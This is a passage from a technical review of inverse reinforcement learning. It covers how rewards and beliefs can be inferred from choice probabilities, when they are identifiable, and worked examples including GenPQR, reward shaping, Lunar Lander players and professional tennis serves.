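GLADIUS trains everything together. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates the work into two standard tasks and also relaxes the anchor assumption. Instead of one action's reward, the observer may know the average reward g(s) under some reference policy μ(a|s). Averaging the softmax identity over μ at τ = 1 gives

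V(s) = g(s) − Σₐ μ(a|s) log π(a|s) + γ Σₐ μ(a|s) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

An anchor is the special case in which μ always picks the same action. If μ is the observed policy, the middle term is its entropy, and the equation sums expected rewards and entropy bonuses. Rare actions then have little effect, because each log probability is multiplied by the action's small probability. In the two-state example, an observer who knows only that the average immediate reward is 0.422 in A and 0.731 in B gets V(B) = 0.731 + 0.582 = 1.313, as before.

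The method, called GenPQR, first trains a classifier to predict actions from states, which gives an estimate of log π. It then starts from Q̂ = 0 and repeatedly fits a regression that predicts

log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ_b μ(b|s′) Q̂(s′,b)

from s and a, using the Q̂ of the previous round. The final reward is Q̂(s,a), minus the average of Q̂ under μ, plus g(s). This average is the negative of V(s). With the anchors used above, it is −1.862 in A and −1.313 in B.

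The paper bounds the error in the reward by a combination of the errors in the two tasks. One factor in the bound is the square root of the largest ratio μ(a|s)/π(a|s). This factor is 10 for an anchor that people choose one time in a hundred, and 1 when μ equals π. Another part of the bound grows as the least likely action becomes rarer, regardless of μ.

The tests compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, a 2020 method by Geng and colleagues that learns the anchor's value only from observations in which somebody took the anchor. GenPQR's regressions use every observation. Both started from the same estimated policy, in a simulation with five actions, five continuous state variables and γ = 0.9:

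| Trajectories | Share of choices that were the anchor | DeepPQR, mean squared error | GenPQR, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

With 40 actions instead of five, the number of anchor choices fell from about 6,400 to 800, and DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. These results support pooling data across actions, but they don't cover the one-in-a-hundred case, because even the "rare" anchor in the table made up 16 per cent of choices. GenPQR's error also depended on the method used to estimate the policy. In a separate comparison with 1,000 trajectories, it was 0.37 with an ordinary classifier and 0.63 with a policy from adversarial IRL.

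Another test, with 20 actions, added a second data set that recorded states and outcomes but not actions. Each outcome equalled the reward plus random noise, so regressing outcomes on states gave an estimate of g. With 5,000 such trajectories, the error was 0.210, compared with 0.443 for GenPQR with a known anchor. With only 100, the second data set brought no improvement.

Comparing policies under the same dynamics and discount factor requires neither an anchor nor g. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that log π can replace the reward in such comparisons. In the two-state example, always stopping has a true total reward of 1 and a total log probability of −0.862, while continuing and taking the low reward has totals of 0 and −1.862, so the difference is 1 under either measure.

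They also provide confidence intervals, which flexible IRL methods generally lack. Machine-learned estimates of the policy and the dynamics can have biases that make ordinary intervals too narrow or put them in the wrong place. The method corrects for the main effect of these errors. If there is enough data and the policy and dynamics estimates are accurate enough, the corrected estimate is approximately normal and has the smallest variance achievable without further assumptions. The theory requires every action's probability to stay above some positive minimum.

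### The smallest reward that fits

When no reward is known in advance, one can still choose among the rewards that fit by a fixed rule. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one with the smallest average square, weighting states and actions by how often they occur in the long run. Every reward that produces the policy has the form

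τ log π(a|s) + f(s) − γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) f(s′)

for some function f, so finding the smallest is a least-squares problem with a single solution. The penalty in IQ-Learn pushes towards much the same reward.

Applying this rule to the two-state example, with each action weighted by how often it occurs in a run, gives rewards of 0.11 for stopping, −0.08 for continuing, 0.19 for high and −0.81 for low. These rewards reproduce the behaviour exactly, but the true rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and nothing about the chooser makes the smaller rewards more likely to be right. Belomestny and colleagues present them as a standard representative of all the rewards that fit.

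In return, the estimate is stable. With known dynamics, the root-mean-square error in the reward is at most τ times that in log π, with both errors using the same long-run weights. This bound assumes that every action's probability is at least some fixed positive amount and that the influence of the starting state fades quickly. An estimate that relies on a rarely chosen anchor action has no such guarantee.

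Belomestny and colleagues also work out how much data the method needs. If the action values have smoothness β (roughly, how many times one can differentiate them) and the state has d variables, the mean squared error falls as N^(−2β/(2β+d)), apart from logarithmic factors. They prove that no method can beat this rate in general, even if the observer knows f. For β = 2, halving this error takes about 2.8 times as much data with two state variables and about 23 times as much with 14, as for the robot arm described earlier. When the dynamics are unknown, the method approximates them with simple functions. The bound multiplies the error of that approximation by 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 38 at γ = 0.95.

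### Reading values off state transitions

Sometimes the observer sees where a process goes but not which actions took it there. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Emanuel Todorov handled this case in 2010, in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*. They used Todorov's model, in which the chooser pays a penalty for shifting the passive dynamics p̄(s′|s). At τ = 1 and without discounting, the chosen probabilities u satisfy

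log(u(s′|s)/p̄(s′|s)) = V(s′) − log Σ_x p̄(x|s) exp V(x)

where x runs over the possible next states. The last term is the same for every next state, so comparing two of them gives the difference in their soft values. If a coin would land heads half the time when left alone, but lands heads 88.1 per cent of the time under somebody's control, the state after heads is worth log(0.881/0.119) = 2 more than the state after tails.

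Dvijotham and Todorov combine many such comparisons by choosing the V that makes the observed transitions most likely. The log-likelihood is concave in V and can be computed without solving the planning problem. The reward of each state then follows from r(s) = V(s) − log Σ_x p̄(x|s) exp V(x). No anchor is needed because the reward depends only on the state, but the data must link the states by enough comparisons to put all the values on one scale. In their tests, the method was orders of magnitude faster than earlier IRL algorithms. Hotz and Miller had avoided solving the planning problem repeatedly 17 years earlier, although Dvijotham and Todorov described their method as the first inverse algorithm to avoid that problem.

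The method requires the passive dynamics, which are rarely recorded. Belomestny and colleagues mention a later approach that estimates the ratio u/p̄ by training a logistic regression classifier to distinguish observed transitions from passive ones. A more basic limitation is that the chooser must be able to influence the odds. If a fair coin that nobody controls lands heads in seven of ten tosses, the method assigns heads a value 0.847 higher than tails for the person watching.

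## What choice probabilities leave undetermined

The methods of the previous section need a known reward in every state, or a known average reward. No amount of choice data can supply either. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that an observer who knows the policy, the dynamics, the discount factor and the temperature lacks only the soft value function to determine the reward, and that any function of the state could be that soft value function.

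### Any function of the state can be the soft value

Take a policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and a discount factor below 1. The theorem says that for any function v of the state, exactly one reward has π as its softmax policy and v as its soft value function:

r_v(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)

At most one reward can produce both π and v, because any such reward must satisfy the softmax identity, and solving the identity for the reward gives this formula. The reward r_v does produce them because, as Nachum and colleagues proved, any policy and function that satisfy the identity everywhere for a given reward are the softmax policy and soft value function for that reward.

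With n states, the data therefore leave n numbers free, one for each reward that an anchor would supply.

If the true reward r has soft value V, and h = V − v, then

r_v(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s)

This is reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. It adds an amount to the reward when the chooser enters a state and subtracts the same amount, adjusted for any discounting, when the chooser leaves. They showed that shaping never changes which policies are optimal in the hard-maximum model. Other changes can also leave the optimal policies the same in that model, such as lowering the reward for an action that is already bad. In the softmax model, lowering that reward makes the action rarer, and shaping is the only change that leaves behaviour the same.

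In the two-state example, suppose we take 0.5 off both rewards in B and add 0.5 to the reward for continuing from A. Every path has the same total reward as before, so every choice probability stays the same. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with deterministic dynamics and a fixed start, behaviour reveals how much more total reward one path has than another. It may not reveal how a path's total is divided among its steps.

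### Equal fits, different forecasts

Setting v to zero everywhere gives the reward τ log π. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator because it fits any behaviour perfectly and only restates the choice probabilities. This is a problem because rewards that fit the data can lead to different forecasts.

Take the earlier change to the two-state example, in which continuing from A ends the process instead of leading to B. The chooser continues with probability 0.269 under the true reward and 0.578 under log π. For a general v, the log-odds of continuing in the changed world are

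r_v(A, continue) − r_v(A, stop) = 0.313 − v(B)

All the rewards in this table fit the original behaviour exactly:

| Reward | Stop | Continue | High | Low | v(B) | Forecast of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.313 | 0.269 |
| log π | −0.862 | −0.549 | −0.313 | −1.313 | 0 | 0.578 |
| Smallest average square | 0.11 | −0.08 | 0.19 | −0.81 | 0.50 | 0.453 |
| v(A) = 0, v(B) = −2 | −0.862 | 1.451 | −2.313 | −3.313 | −2 | 0.910 |

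Since v(B) can be any number, the data are consistent with any forecast strictly between 0 and 1. Belomestny and colleagues would select the reward in the third row, and its forecast is far from correct.

The failure depends on how the observer records the shaping term. Ng, Harada and Russell attached it to the state the chooser reaches, as γh(s′) − h(s). In that form it cancels under any dynamics, because a bonus for arriving in B disappears when continuing no longer leads there. The formula for r_v averages over the old dynamics, so the bonus for arriving in B becomes a bonus for continuing, which the chooser still receives after the dynamics change. In the original process, continuing always leads to B, so the observer can't tell from the data whether the chooser wanted to continue or to reach B.

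### Scale and patience

Two further ambiguities appear if the observer doesn't know the temperature or the discount factor. Doubling both the temperature and every reward leaves choice probabilities unchanged in every environment. A careful person with weak preferences can therefore behave exactly like an erratic person with strong ones, and observing either person in more environments doesn't distinguish them.

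Setting τ to 1 is harmless if everything in a forecast is in the same inferred units, but it matters when the forecast involves money. In B, the log-odds of the high reward are 1. If the observer knows that "high" pays $5 and "low" pays nothing, then τ must be $5, and a $1 subsidy on the low reward would lower those log-odds by 0.2. Without knowing any payoff in dollars, the observer can't tell how much a dollar affects the choice. Villin and colleagues show that assuming the wrong temperature also adds an error to their guarantee for new environments.

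The theorem holds for every discount factor below 1, so one policy in one environment is consistent with all of them. If the observer assumed γ = 0, meaning that the chooser ignores the future, they would infer that the reward for continuing is 0.313 higher than the reward for stopping. Such a chooser would still continue with probability 0.578 in the changed world. The reward log π leads to the same forecast at every discount factor, because all its soft values are zero.

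To separate the discount factor from the rewards, the observer needs situations with the same immediate rewards but different futures. Suppose a state A′ offers the same rewards as A, but continuing from it ends the process. The log-odds of continuing are 0.313 in A and −1 in A′, so γV(B) must equal the difference, 1.313. If an anchor in B shows that V(B) is 1.313, then γ is 1. Rawat and Rust cite a 2020 result by Abbring and Daljord that certain restrictions on rewards identify the discount factor, provided that people's beliefs about the dynamics are correct. They also cite 2024 work by Yao and colleagues that infers both rewards and discount factors from experts with different planning horizons.

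### Watching the same reward in a second environment

Behaviour in the changed world is hard to predict, but observing it can reveal the rewards in B. If the chooser continues there with probability 0.269, then 0.313 − v(B) must be −1, so v(B) is 1.313 and the rewards in B are 1 and 0. v(A) is still undetermined, because no action in either world leads to A. Raising both rewards in A by the same amount would affect behaviour only in a world where the chooser could choose whether to return to A.

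In general, suppose that people with the same reward and temperature act under dynamics p₁ and p₂, with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. Each policy gives a formula for the reward, and equating the two formulas gives

v₁(s) − γ₁ Σₛ′ p₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) − v₂(s) + γ₂ Σₛ′ p₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′) = τ log π₂(a|s) − τ log π₁(a|s)

There is one equation for each state and action, and 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn Cao and colleagues' condition into a test that a computer can run. They prove that the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients on the left has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. With three environments,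 the required rank is 3n − 1.

Like the mean of the hidden payoffs, the remaining constant doesn't affect choice probabilities in an endless process but can change them when some actions end the process. In the two-state example, adding 1 to every reward would raise the probability of continuing from 0.578 to 0.788, because continuing collects the extra 1 twice.

The rank condition seems easy to meet when actions have varied effects. Rolland and colleagues randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions, and found the required rank of 35 in all 100 trials. The condition also held for two versions of a 100-square grid, where moves went to a random neighbouring square with probability 0.4 in one and 0.2 in the other.

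But no number of environments is enough to identify the reward if part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions. Suppose Harold Zurcher enjoys sunny months. His decisions about replacing engines don't affect the weather, so this enjoyment doesn't influence them in any climate, and no record of replacements could reveal it. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable, even up to a constant, when the state includes such a variable. Economic models often include one, such as customer demand or stock market movements.

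### Discount factors, state-only rewards and deadlines

The dynamics don't have to change if the observer can see the same reward under two discount factors. Suppose that adding some u(s,a) to the reward goes unnoticed at both γ₁ and γ₂. Then u is a shaping term for both, so there are functions v₁ and v₂ with

u(s,a) = v₁(s) − γ₁ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) = v₂(s) − γ₂ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) v₂(s′)

After rearranging, the expected value of γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂ at the next state equals v₁(s) − v₂(s), which doesn't depend on the action. Suppose that constants are the only functions whose expected value at the next state is the same for every action in each state. Then γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂ is constant, and so is v₁ − v₂. Because the discount factors differ, v₁ and v₂ are both constant, and so is u. Rolland and colleagues show that this condition on the dynamics is also necessary.

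The same condition decides whether one policy identifies a reward that depends only on the state. Such a reward cancels when we compare two actions:

τ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = γ Σₛ′ [p(s′|s,a) − p(s′|s,b)] V(s′)

Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain the policy if and only if these equations have a solution. There are usually more equations than unknowns, so data can contradict the assumption of a state-only reward. They do in the two-state example, where both actions in B end the process. A state-only reward would make those actions equally likely, but the chooser takes the high-reward action 73 per cent of the time.

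Cao and colleagues show that for deterministic dynamics the condition is that chains of linked states join all the states, the same condition Fu and colleagues used for adversarial IRL. A piece that must move to an adjacent square of a chessboard on every turn fails this condition. Its starting square determines the colour of its square at every later step, so a reward for being on black squares adds the same amount to every path and never affects a move. When outcomes are random, the condition isn't enough. If there is only one action, for instance, every state may be linked to every other, but there are no choices to learn from.

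A known deadline can make it possible to identify rewards that depend on both the state and the action. At the last step nothing follows, so the log-odds between two actions give the difference in their rewards. One step earlier, the log-odds also include the discounted difference in the soft values of what follows. The change in log-odds between the two steps therefore provides information about soft values that a policy that stays the same over time can't. Kim and colleagues study this case for deterministic dynamics with a fixed reward and no terminal reward. They draw a graph whose nodes are state-action pairs, with an arrow from one pair to another if the second can follow the first.

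If every point in the graph can reach every other and the deadline is long enough, the reward can be identified up to a constant if and only if no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. Every loop on the chessboard has an even length, so the reward remains ambiguous. Letting the piece stay put on a single square would add a loop of length one and remove this ambiguity. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values in a maze to let the mouse stand still.

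Random outcomes can also make this fail. In one of their examples, every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state's reward is 10 higher than the rest. The best policy picks actions uniformly, as it would if all states were equally good. Cao and colleagues extend the deadline result to random dynamics, provided that different action sequences produce sufficiently different patterns of state visits.

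An anchor action replaces these conditions with n assumed rewards, one for each free number. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", since wrong values for these rewards still give a perfect fit. In the two-state example, assuming that the low reward in B is 1 instead of 0 gives v(B) = 2.313 and lowers the forecast for the changed world from 0.269 to 0.119.

### Near misses with finite data

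All these conditions assume that the observer knows the policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that a rank condition may be of little use without that knowledge. Its example has two states and two actions, with γ = 0.9, and the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the chooser does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β.

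The rank condition holds for any β above zero, so perfect knowledge of both policies would identify the reward up to a constant. But reversing the sign of the true reward, which makes state 1 the bad one, still fits the first environment perfectly, because actions have no effect there and the chooser picks at random under either reward. In the second environment, the reversed reward's misfit approaches zero as β does. At β = 0.05 and τ = 1, the probability that the chooser in state 0 avoids the action that tends to keep it there is 0.512. Under the reversed reward, that probability would be 0.488. It would take about 7,500 choices in state 0 to reliably distinguish the observed frequency from one half (a gap of two standard errors).

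The reversed reward predicts poorly in other environments. If each action led with certainty to a different state, the chooser would reach state 1 with probability 0.711 under the true reward, but 0.289 under the reversed one.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how different two environments are. The shaping terms of each environment form a subspace of the space of all rewards, and the rank condition holds when two such subspaces share only constants. Their measure uses the angles between the subspaces, because a small angle means that some change to the reward barely affects the expert's choices in either environment. If the angles are large enough, a reward that nearly fits both experts is nearly right under any dynamics. They also prove that a reward inferred from a single expert can transfer to small changes in the dynamics.

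Estimating the dynamics creates a similar problem. Random errors almost always make dependent equations look independent, so the rank of an estimated matrix can be misleading. Rolland and colleagues give a safer test, which requires the second-smallest singular value of the combined matrix to exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions and the estimated transition matrices are within ε of the true ones. With five actions and γ = 0.9, that threshold is about 2.8ε.

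Villin and colleagues choose which environment to observe next by estimating how much they would learn from each one, using the second derivative of the soft value with respect to the reward weights. This derivative is zero in directions that behaviour can't reveal, including shaping, and large in directions where a small change in the reward would alter behaviour a lot. After n rounds, the loss from using the inferred reward in any of the available environments falls roughly as 1/n. For dynamics outside the available set, some error may remain however many rounds are run. In their tests, the method matched the performance of the alternatives with as few as a fifth of the demonstrations.

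### Forecasts that survive

Many predictions don't require the full reward. Kalouptsidi and colleagues studied which ones economists can still trust without it, and described their 2021 results as a "call for caution while leaving room for optimism" (quoted in Rawat and Rust).

The easiest case is a known payment added to some action while the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Every candidate reward equals the true one plus a shaping term. Adding the payment to both leaves that term unchanged, so all candidates predict the same new behaviour. In the two-state example, a subsidy of 0.5 on the low reward raises the probability of continuing from 0.578 to 0.616 under every reward in the table. It also raises the soft value of A by 0.096 under all of them, so the observer can calculate the chooser's gain but not its original soft value. The candidates also agree when an action is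 banned. If the low reward is no longer available, they all predict that the chooser continues half the time.

A percentage change to one action's payoff is different, because the observer has to know the payoff's actual value to predict the effect. Halving the high reward in B should lower its probability from 0.731 to 0.622. If the observer uses log π as the reward, the high reward is −0.313, so halving it raises it to −0.157, and the predicted probability rises to 0.761.

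Rolland and colleagues show that a forecast remains correct under new dynamics if and only if every change to the reward that leaves the choice probabilities the same in all the observed environments also leaves them the same in the new one. For a single new environment, this condition is much weaker than full identification of the reward. In 2023, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had already shown that exact forecasts across a range of dynamics that can vary in every direction require knowing the reward up to a constant.

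Rolland and colleagues tested their condition on a grid where wind pushes a walker, with the wind's direction as part of the state. The walker can't influence the wind, so they can't identify the reward however many experts they observe. But after observing four experts under different wind patterns, they could train an optimal policy for a new pattern, and observing more experts didn't help. They suspect the number four reflects the number of wind directions.

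Their other test used a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates outside its control. The model has 400 states, so identification requires a rank of 799, and two environments with different volatility gave only 552. The inferred reward still predicted the firm's behaviour correctly in a new environment where productivity was 15 times as volatile as in the more volatile of those two. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment, the original two environments identified it exactly, including its additive constant.

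## Inferring beliefs about dynamics from choices

The methods so far use the dynamics to infer the reward, and assume that the chooser knows the dynamics too, which economists call rational expectations. But people often misjudge what their actions will do. When the reward is clear, an observer can hold it fixed and solve for the chooser's beliefs about the dynamics. The temperature is 1 in this section, except in the tennis study, which estimates it.

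### Too fond of a gamble

Suppose a person facing the earlier choice between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 2 or 0 gambles 60 per cent of the time. In the causal model, the gamble is worth log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 more to this person than the sure reward, or 1.405 in total. An observer who knows that the prize is worth 2 solves 2q = 1.405 and infers that the person believes the chance of winning is q = 0.70. An observer who assumes that the person knows the coin is fair solves 0.5w = 1.405 and infers that the prize is worth w = 2.81. The choices determine only the product qw, so observing more of the same gambles can't determine q and w separately.

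A taste for risk is a third explanation. Interpreted as a model of someone who likes risk, the trajectory model predicts 60.7 per cent with a fair coin and a prize of 2. It would take about 20,000 choices to distinguish that reliably from 60 per cent, and a slightly weaker taste for risk would predict exactly 60 per cent.

The three explanations disagree about what happens next. If we convince the person that the coin is fair, the mistaken believer starts gambling half the time, while the other two carry on as before. New choices can also separate them:

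| New choice | Believes the chance is 0.70 | Values the prize at 2.81 | Likes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize for certain, or the sure reward of 1 | takes the prize 73% of the time | 86% | 73% |
| The same gamble, but the other side of the coin wins | gambles 40% of the time | 60% | 60% |

Someone who feels lucky whichever side they back would look like a risk-lover in the second row. Higher stakes would help tell the two apart. If we double both the sure reward and the prize, the person who feels lucky should gamble 69 per cent of the time and the risk-lover 78 per cent.

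### How much choices reveal about beliefs

Let p̂(s′|s,a) be the dynamics that the chooser believes in. Rearranging the softmax identity gives

γ Σₛ′ p̂(s′|s,a) V(s′) = V(s) − r(s,a) + log π(a|s)

where V is the soft value function under those beliefs. For each action, the choices carry information about one average, the value that the chooser expects to find in the next state. With two possible outcomes of known value, that average determines the probabilities. With three, it doesn't. If the gamble could give 0, 2 or 4, then an average of 1.405 would fit a 70 per cent chance of 2 and no chance of 4, or a 35 per cent chance of 4 and no chance of 2.

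A policy has too few independent numbers to determine unrestricted beliefs about dynamics, and the shortfall grows quickly with the number of states. With n states and k actions, the policy has n(k − 1) independent numbers and the beliefs have nk(n − 1). For ten states and two actions, 10 numbers would have to determine 180. An observer therefore needs choices under several known rewards or a model of beliefs with few unknowns, and usually both.

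### Beliefs of people at the controls

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for people who steer a machine badly because they misunderstand how it responds. They first watch the person perform training tasks with known rewards, such as moving to a marked target. The reward rᵢ differs from task to task, but they assume that the person's beliefs stay the same. A program then looks for one p̂, and one Qᵢ for each task, that make the observed actions as likely as possible while satisfying the soft Bellman equation:

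Qᵢ(s,a) = Σₛ′ p̂(s′|s,a) [rᵢ(s,a,s′) + γVᵢ(s′)]

As in Su and Judd's approach to fitting rewards, the equation has to hold only at the end of the search. The program minimises

−Σ log πᵢ(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ (left side − right side)²

where ρ sets the penalty for violating the equation. When states are continuous, the program checks the equation at a sample of states and assumes that the person expects a single definite result from each action.

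A single training task isn't enough, because the program could conclude that the person expected each action to lead straight to the target. More tasks rule this out, because one set of beliefs has to explain the behaviour in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also try a restriction called action intent, which assumes the person expects only results that some available action can really produce, as if they had mixed up the buttons.

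This restriction can reduce the number of tasks needed to infer the beliefs. On a grid of 49 squares with four actions, unrestricted beliefs have 9,408 free parameters and the policy for one task supplies 147 independent values, so at least 64 tasks would be needed. Under action intent, the beliefs have 588 free parameters, and four tasks could be enough.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on such a grid with simulated users whose buttons were scrambled, using 1,000 demonstrations per task. The inferred beliefs became more accurate with more tasks. Action intent helped when the buttons were scrambled in the same way everywhere, but had mixed effects when the scrambling varied from square to square.

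In a second simulation, the arrow keys accelerated a point that kept moving once pushed, but the user believed that the keys set the point's velocity directly and that it had no inertia. Psychologists have found that real people also tend to underestimate inertia. The method recovered the user's mistaken beliefs. In the model it learned, none of the point's velocity carried over to the next step, whereas in the actual simulation all of it did.

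In the third simulation, rewards were inferred from the choices of a user with scrambled buttons. Maximum causal entropy IRL failed when it assumed the user knew the real dynamics, but succeeded when it used the beliefs learned by the new method. All three simulations favoured the new method because their users planned almost optimally given their beliefs, as the method assumes.

### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

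In the harder test, twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft gently between two flags. Nine possible flag positions gave nine training tasks. The game has seven physics settings, including engine power and game speed, and the program represented the players' beliefs as weights on 100 random combinations of these settings. It inferred that players expected the game to run more slowly than it did. This fits how they crashed, as though they had underestimated gravity.

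The program then used these beliefs to help. Whenever a player pressed a key, it worked out what the player expected to happen and carried out whichever action would really produce the most similar result. It didn't need to know where the player wanted to land. Each person played 45 games with help and 45 without:

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 18 | 84 |
| "My intended actions were carried out" (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 5.25 |
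| "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" (1 to 7) | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| "I landed between the flags" (1 to 7) | 1.92 | 4.00 |

Players landed successfully more often and crashed less often with help, and both differences were highly significant (p < 0.0001).

The study is good evidence that the help works, but weaker evidence about what the players believed. The help lowered the craft's average speed by 30 per cent. A player who understands the physics perfectly but reacts slowly would also do better with a slower craft, and might make the same kinds of mistakes as someone who expects a slower game. Reddy and colleagues compared their help with no help, but a comparison with a simple speed limit would have been more informative.

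### Professional tennis serves

We can fairly safely assume that tennis players want to win. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) gave the server a reward of 1 for winning a service game and 0 for losing it, and asked what servers believe about their own serves. A service game is a series of points, won by the first player with at least four points and a lead of at least two. The server aims each serve to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body, and gets a second attempt after a miss.

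The relevant beliefs concern the chances that a serve in each direction lands in and that the server then wins the rally. Both chances may depend on the score and on the directions of the two previous first serves, which Anderson and colleagues call muscle memory. That makes 298 states and 1,788 probabilities, but most pairs of players had only 100 to 200 recorded service games. Anderson and colleagues therefore describe all the probabilities with 32 parameters. According to Rawat and Rust, this restriction and the known reward make it possible to identify the beliefs.

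They estimated the 32 parameters in two ways. One estimate uses only the outcomes of serves, so it measures the real chances. The other requires the same parameters to explain the outcomes and also the server's choices of direction, through softmax probabilities and a soft Bellman equation. If servers judge their chances correctly, the two estimates should agree. In the model where the server plans to win the whole game, they usually don't:

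| Server and receiver | Service games won | Chance of winning under the inferred beliefs | Chance with the best choice of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 78.6% | 64.1% | 88.4% |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71.2% | 65.0% | 91.6% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 82.9% | 79.7% | 93.7% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72.1% | 58.4% | 86.9% |
| Sampras to Agassi | 88.5% | 75.7% | 94.9% |

The pessimism comes partly from how the model explains varied serves. The best-fitting temperatures were tiny, about 0.00008 for Nadal serving to Federer. At a temperature of 0.0001, a server who splits serves 60 to 40 between two directions must believe that choosing one over the other changes the chance of winning the game by only 0.00004. The model therefore has to assume that the server considers all the directions almost equally good. The real outcomes suggest larger differences, and the compromise between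 fitting the choices and fitting the outcomes distorts the estimated chances.

The inferred beliefs also depend on how far ahead the server is assumed to plan. Anderson and colleagues tried one model in which the server considers only the current point and another in which the server considers only the current serve. They compared the models using a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The point model scored best for four of ten elite pairs, the single-serve model for three and the whole-game model for one. For the other two, a flexible description of the serves with no planning scored best. Under the beliefs inferred with the point model, Nadal wins 80.7 per cent of service games against Federer, close to the real figure. So even when the reward is known, an observer who assumes that players plan further ahead than they do can wrongly infer that they are pessimistic.

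Anderson and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the wins that servers miss to wrong beliefs rather than poor planning. A server who used the real chances but planned only for the current point would do nearly as well as one who planned for the whole game. The scoring magnifies small mistakes, since raising the chance of winning each point from 50 to 55 per cent raises the chance of winning the game to 62.3 per cent.

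The gains in the last column of the table are probably too large. Anderson and colleagues calculated them by assuming that the receiver doesn't adapt, which they acknowledge would not last. They also chose the best directions using noisy estimates, which tends to favour directions whose chances happen to be overestimated. To check for this, they tested the same directions against 500 random variations of the estimated chances, but they centred the variations on the original estimates, so the check can't remove all of the bias.

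Other researchers have found much smaller errors in professional serving. If players mix their serves optimally, every direction they use should have the same chance of success. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) examined nearly half a million serves from 3,000 matches in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* and found that men's win rates were very close to this prediction. Anderson and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to muscle memory. When they leave it out, they can reject equal chances of winning the point for only two of the ten pairs, compared with nine when they include it. Yet for eight of the ten pairs, they found no statistically significant effect of earlier serves on outcomes. They suggest that receivers adjust and cancel the effect. That may be right, but the case for mistaken beliefs then depends heavily on an effect that is hard to detect in the outcomes.

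### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

Often neither the reward nor the beliefs are known. In 2016, Michael Herman and colleagues proposed a way to estimate rewards and dynamics together. They fit their model to both people's choices and the transitions that follow, so the choices help to estimate the dynamics where few transitions were recorded. For instance, if drivers consistently avoid a road, that is some evidence about where it leads. According to Reddy and colleagues, the framework allows for mistaken beliefs, but the algorithm and experiments require beliefs to match the real dynamics. This requirement makes it possible to separate the reward from the beliefs, but it also rules out the mistakes that we might want to find.

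Reddy and colleagues tested a variant on their user with scrambled buttons. The variant learned rewards that were better than random ones but much worse than those from their own method, which had the advantage of training on tasks with known rewards.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let beliefs differ from reality but treat large differences as unlikely. They choose the reward and the beliefs that maximise the average of

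log π(a|s) + λ log p̂(s′|s,a)

over the recorded data, where π is the softmax policy for that reward and those beliefs. The first term measures how well they explain the choices, and the second how well the beliefs predict what really happened. The weight λ states how accurate the observer thinks the demonstrator's beliefs are.

Without the second term, the program can explain a popular action equally well by raising its reward or by making its believed results better. To see what the second term changes, suppose that the gambler wins half of the gambles. If the size of the prize is unknown, any positive λ gives a believed chance of 0.5 and a prize worth 2.81. The method attributes all of the odd behaviour to the reward by default, because the beliefs can then fit the outcomes perfectly. If the observer knows that the prize is worth 2, the believed chance depends on λ, which the observer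 has to choose. It is 0.66 at λ = 0.1, 0.56 at λ = 1 and 0.51 at λ = 10.

Wei and colleagues mainly wanted to train policies that work well in practice, and a large λ helps with this. It makes the beliefs accurate wherever there are data. Elsewhere, the fit improves when the soft value of the starting state falls, so the program makes the believed results of untried actions as bad as possible. A policy trained on these beliefs stays close to what the demonstrator did and avoids exploiting errors in the model. In simulated robot tasks, their algorithms outperformed the leading methods that learn from recorded data alone. However, there is no reason to think that the demonstrator expects the worst from every untried action, so these parts of p̂ are little evidence of the demonstrator's beliefs.

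### How far a wrong model can mislead

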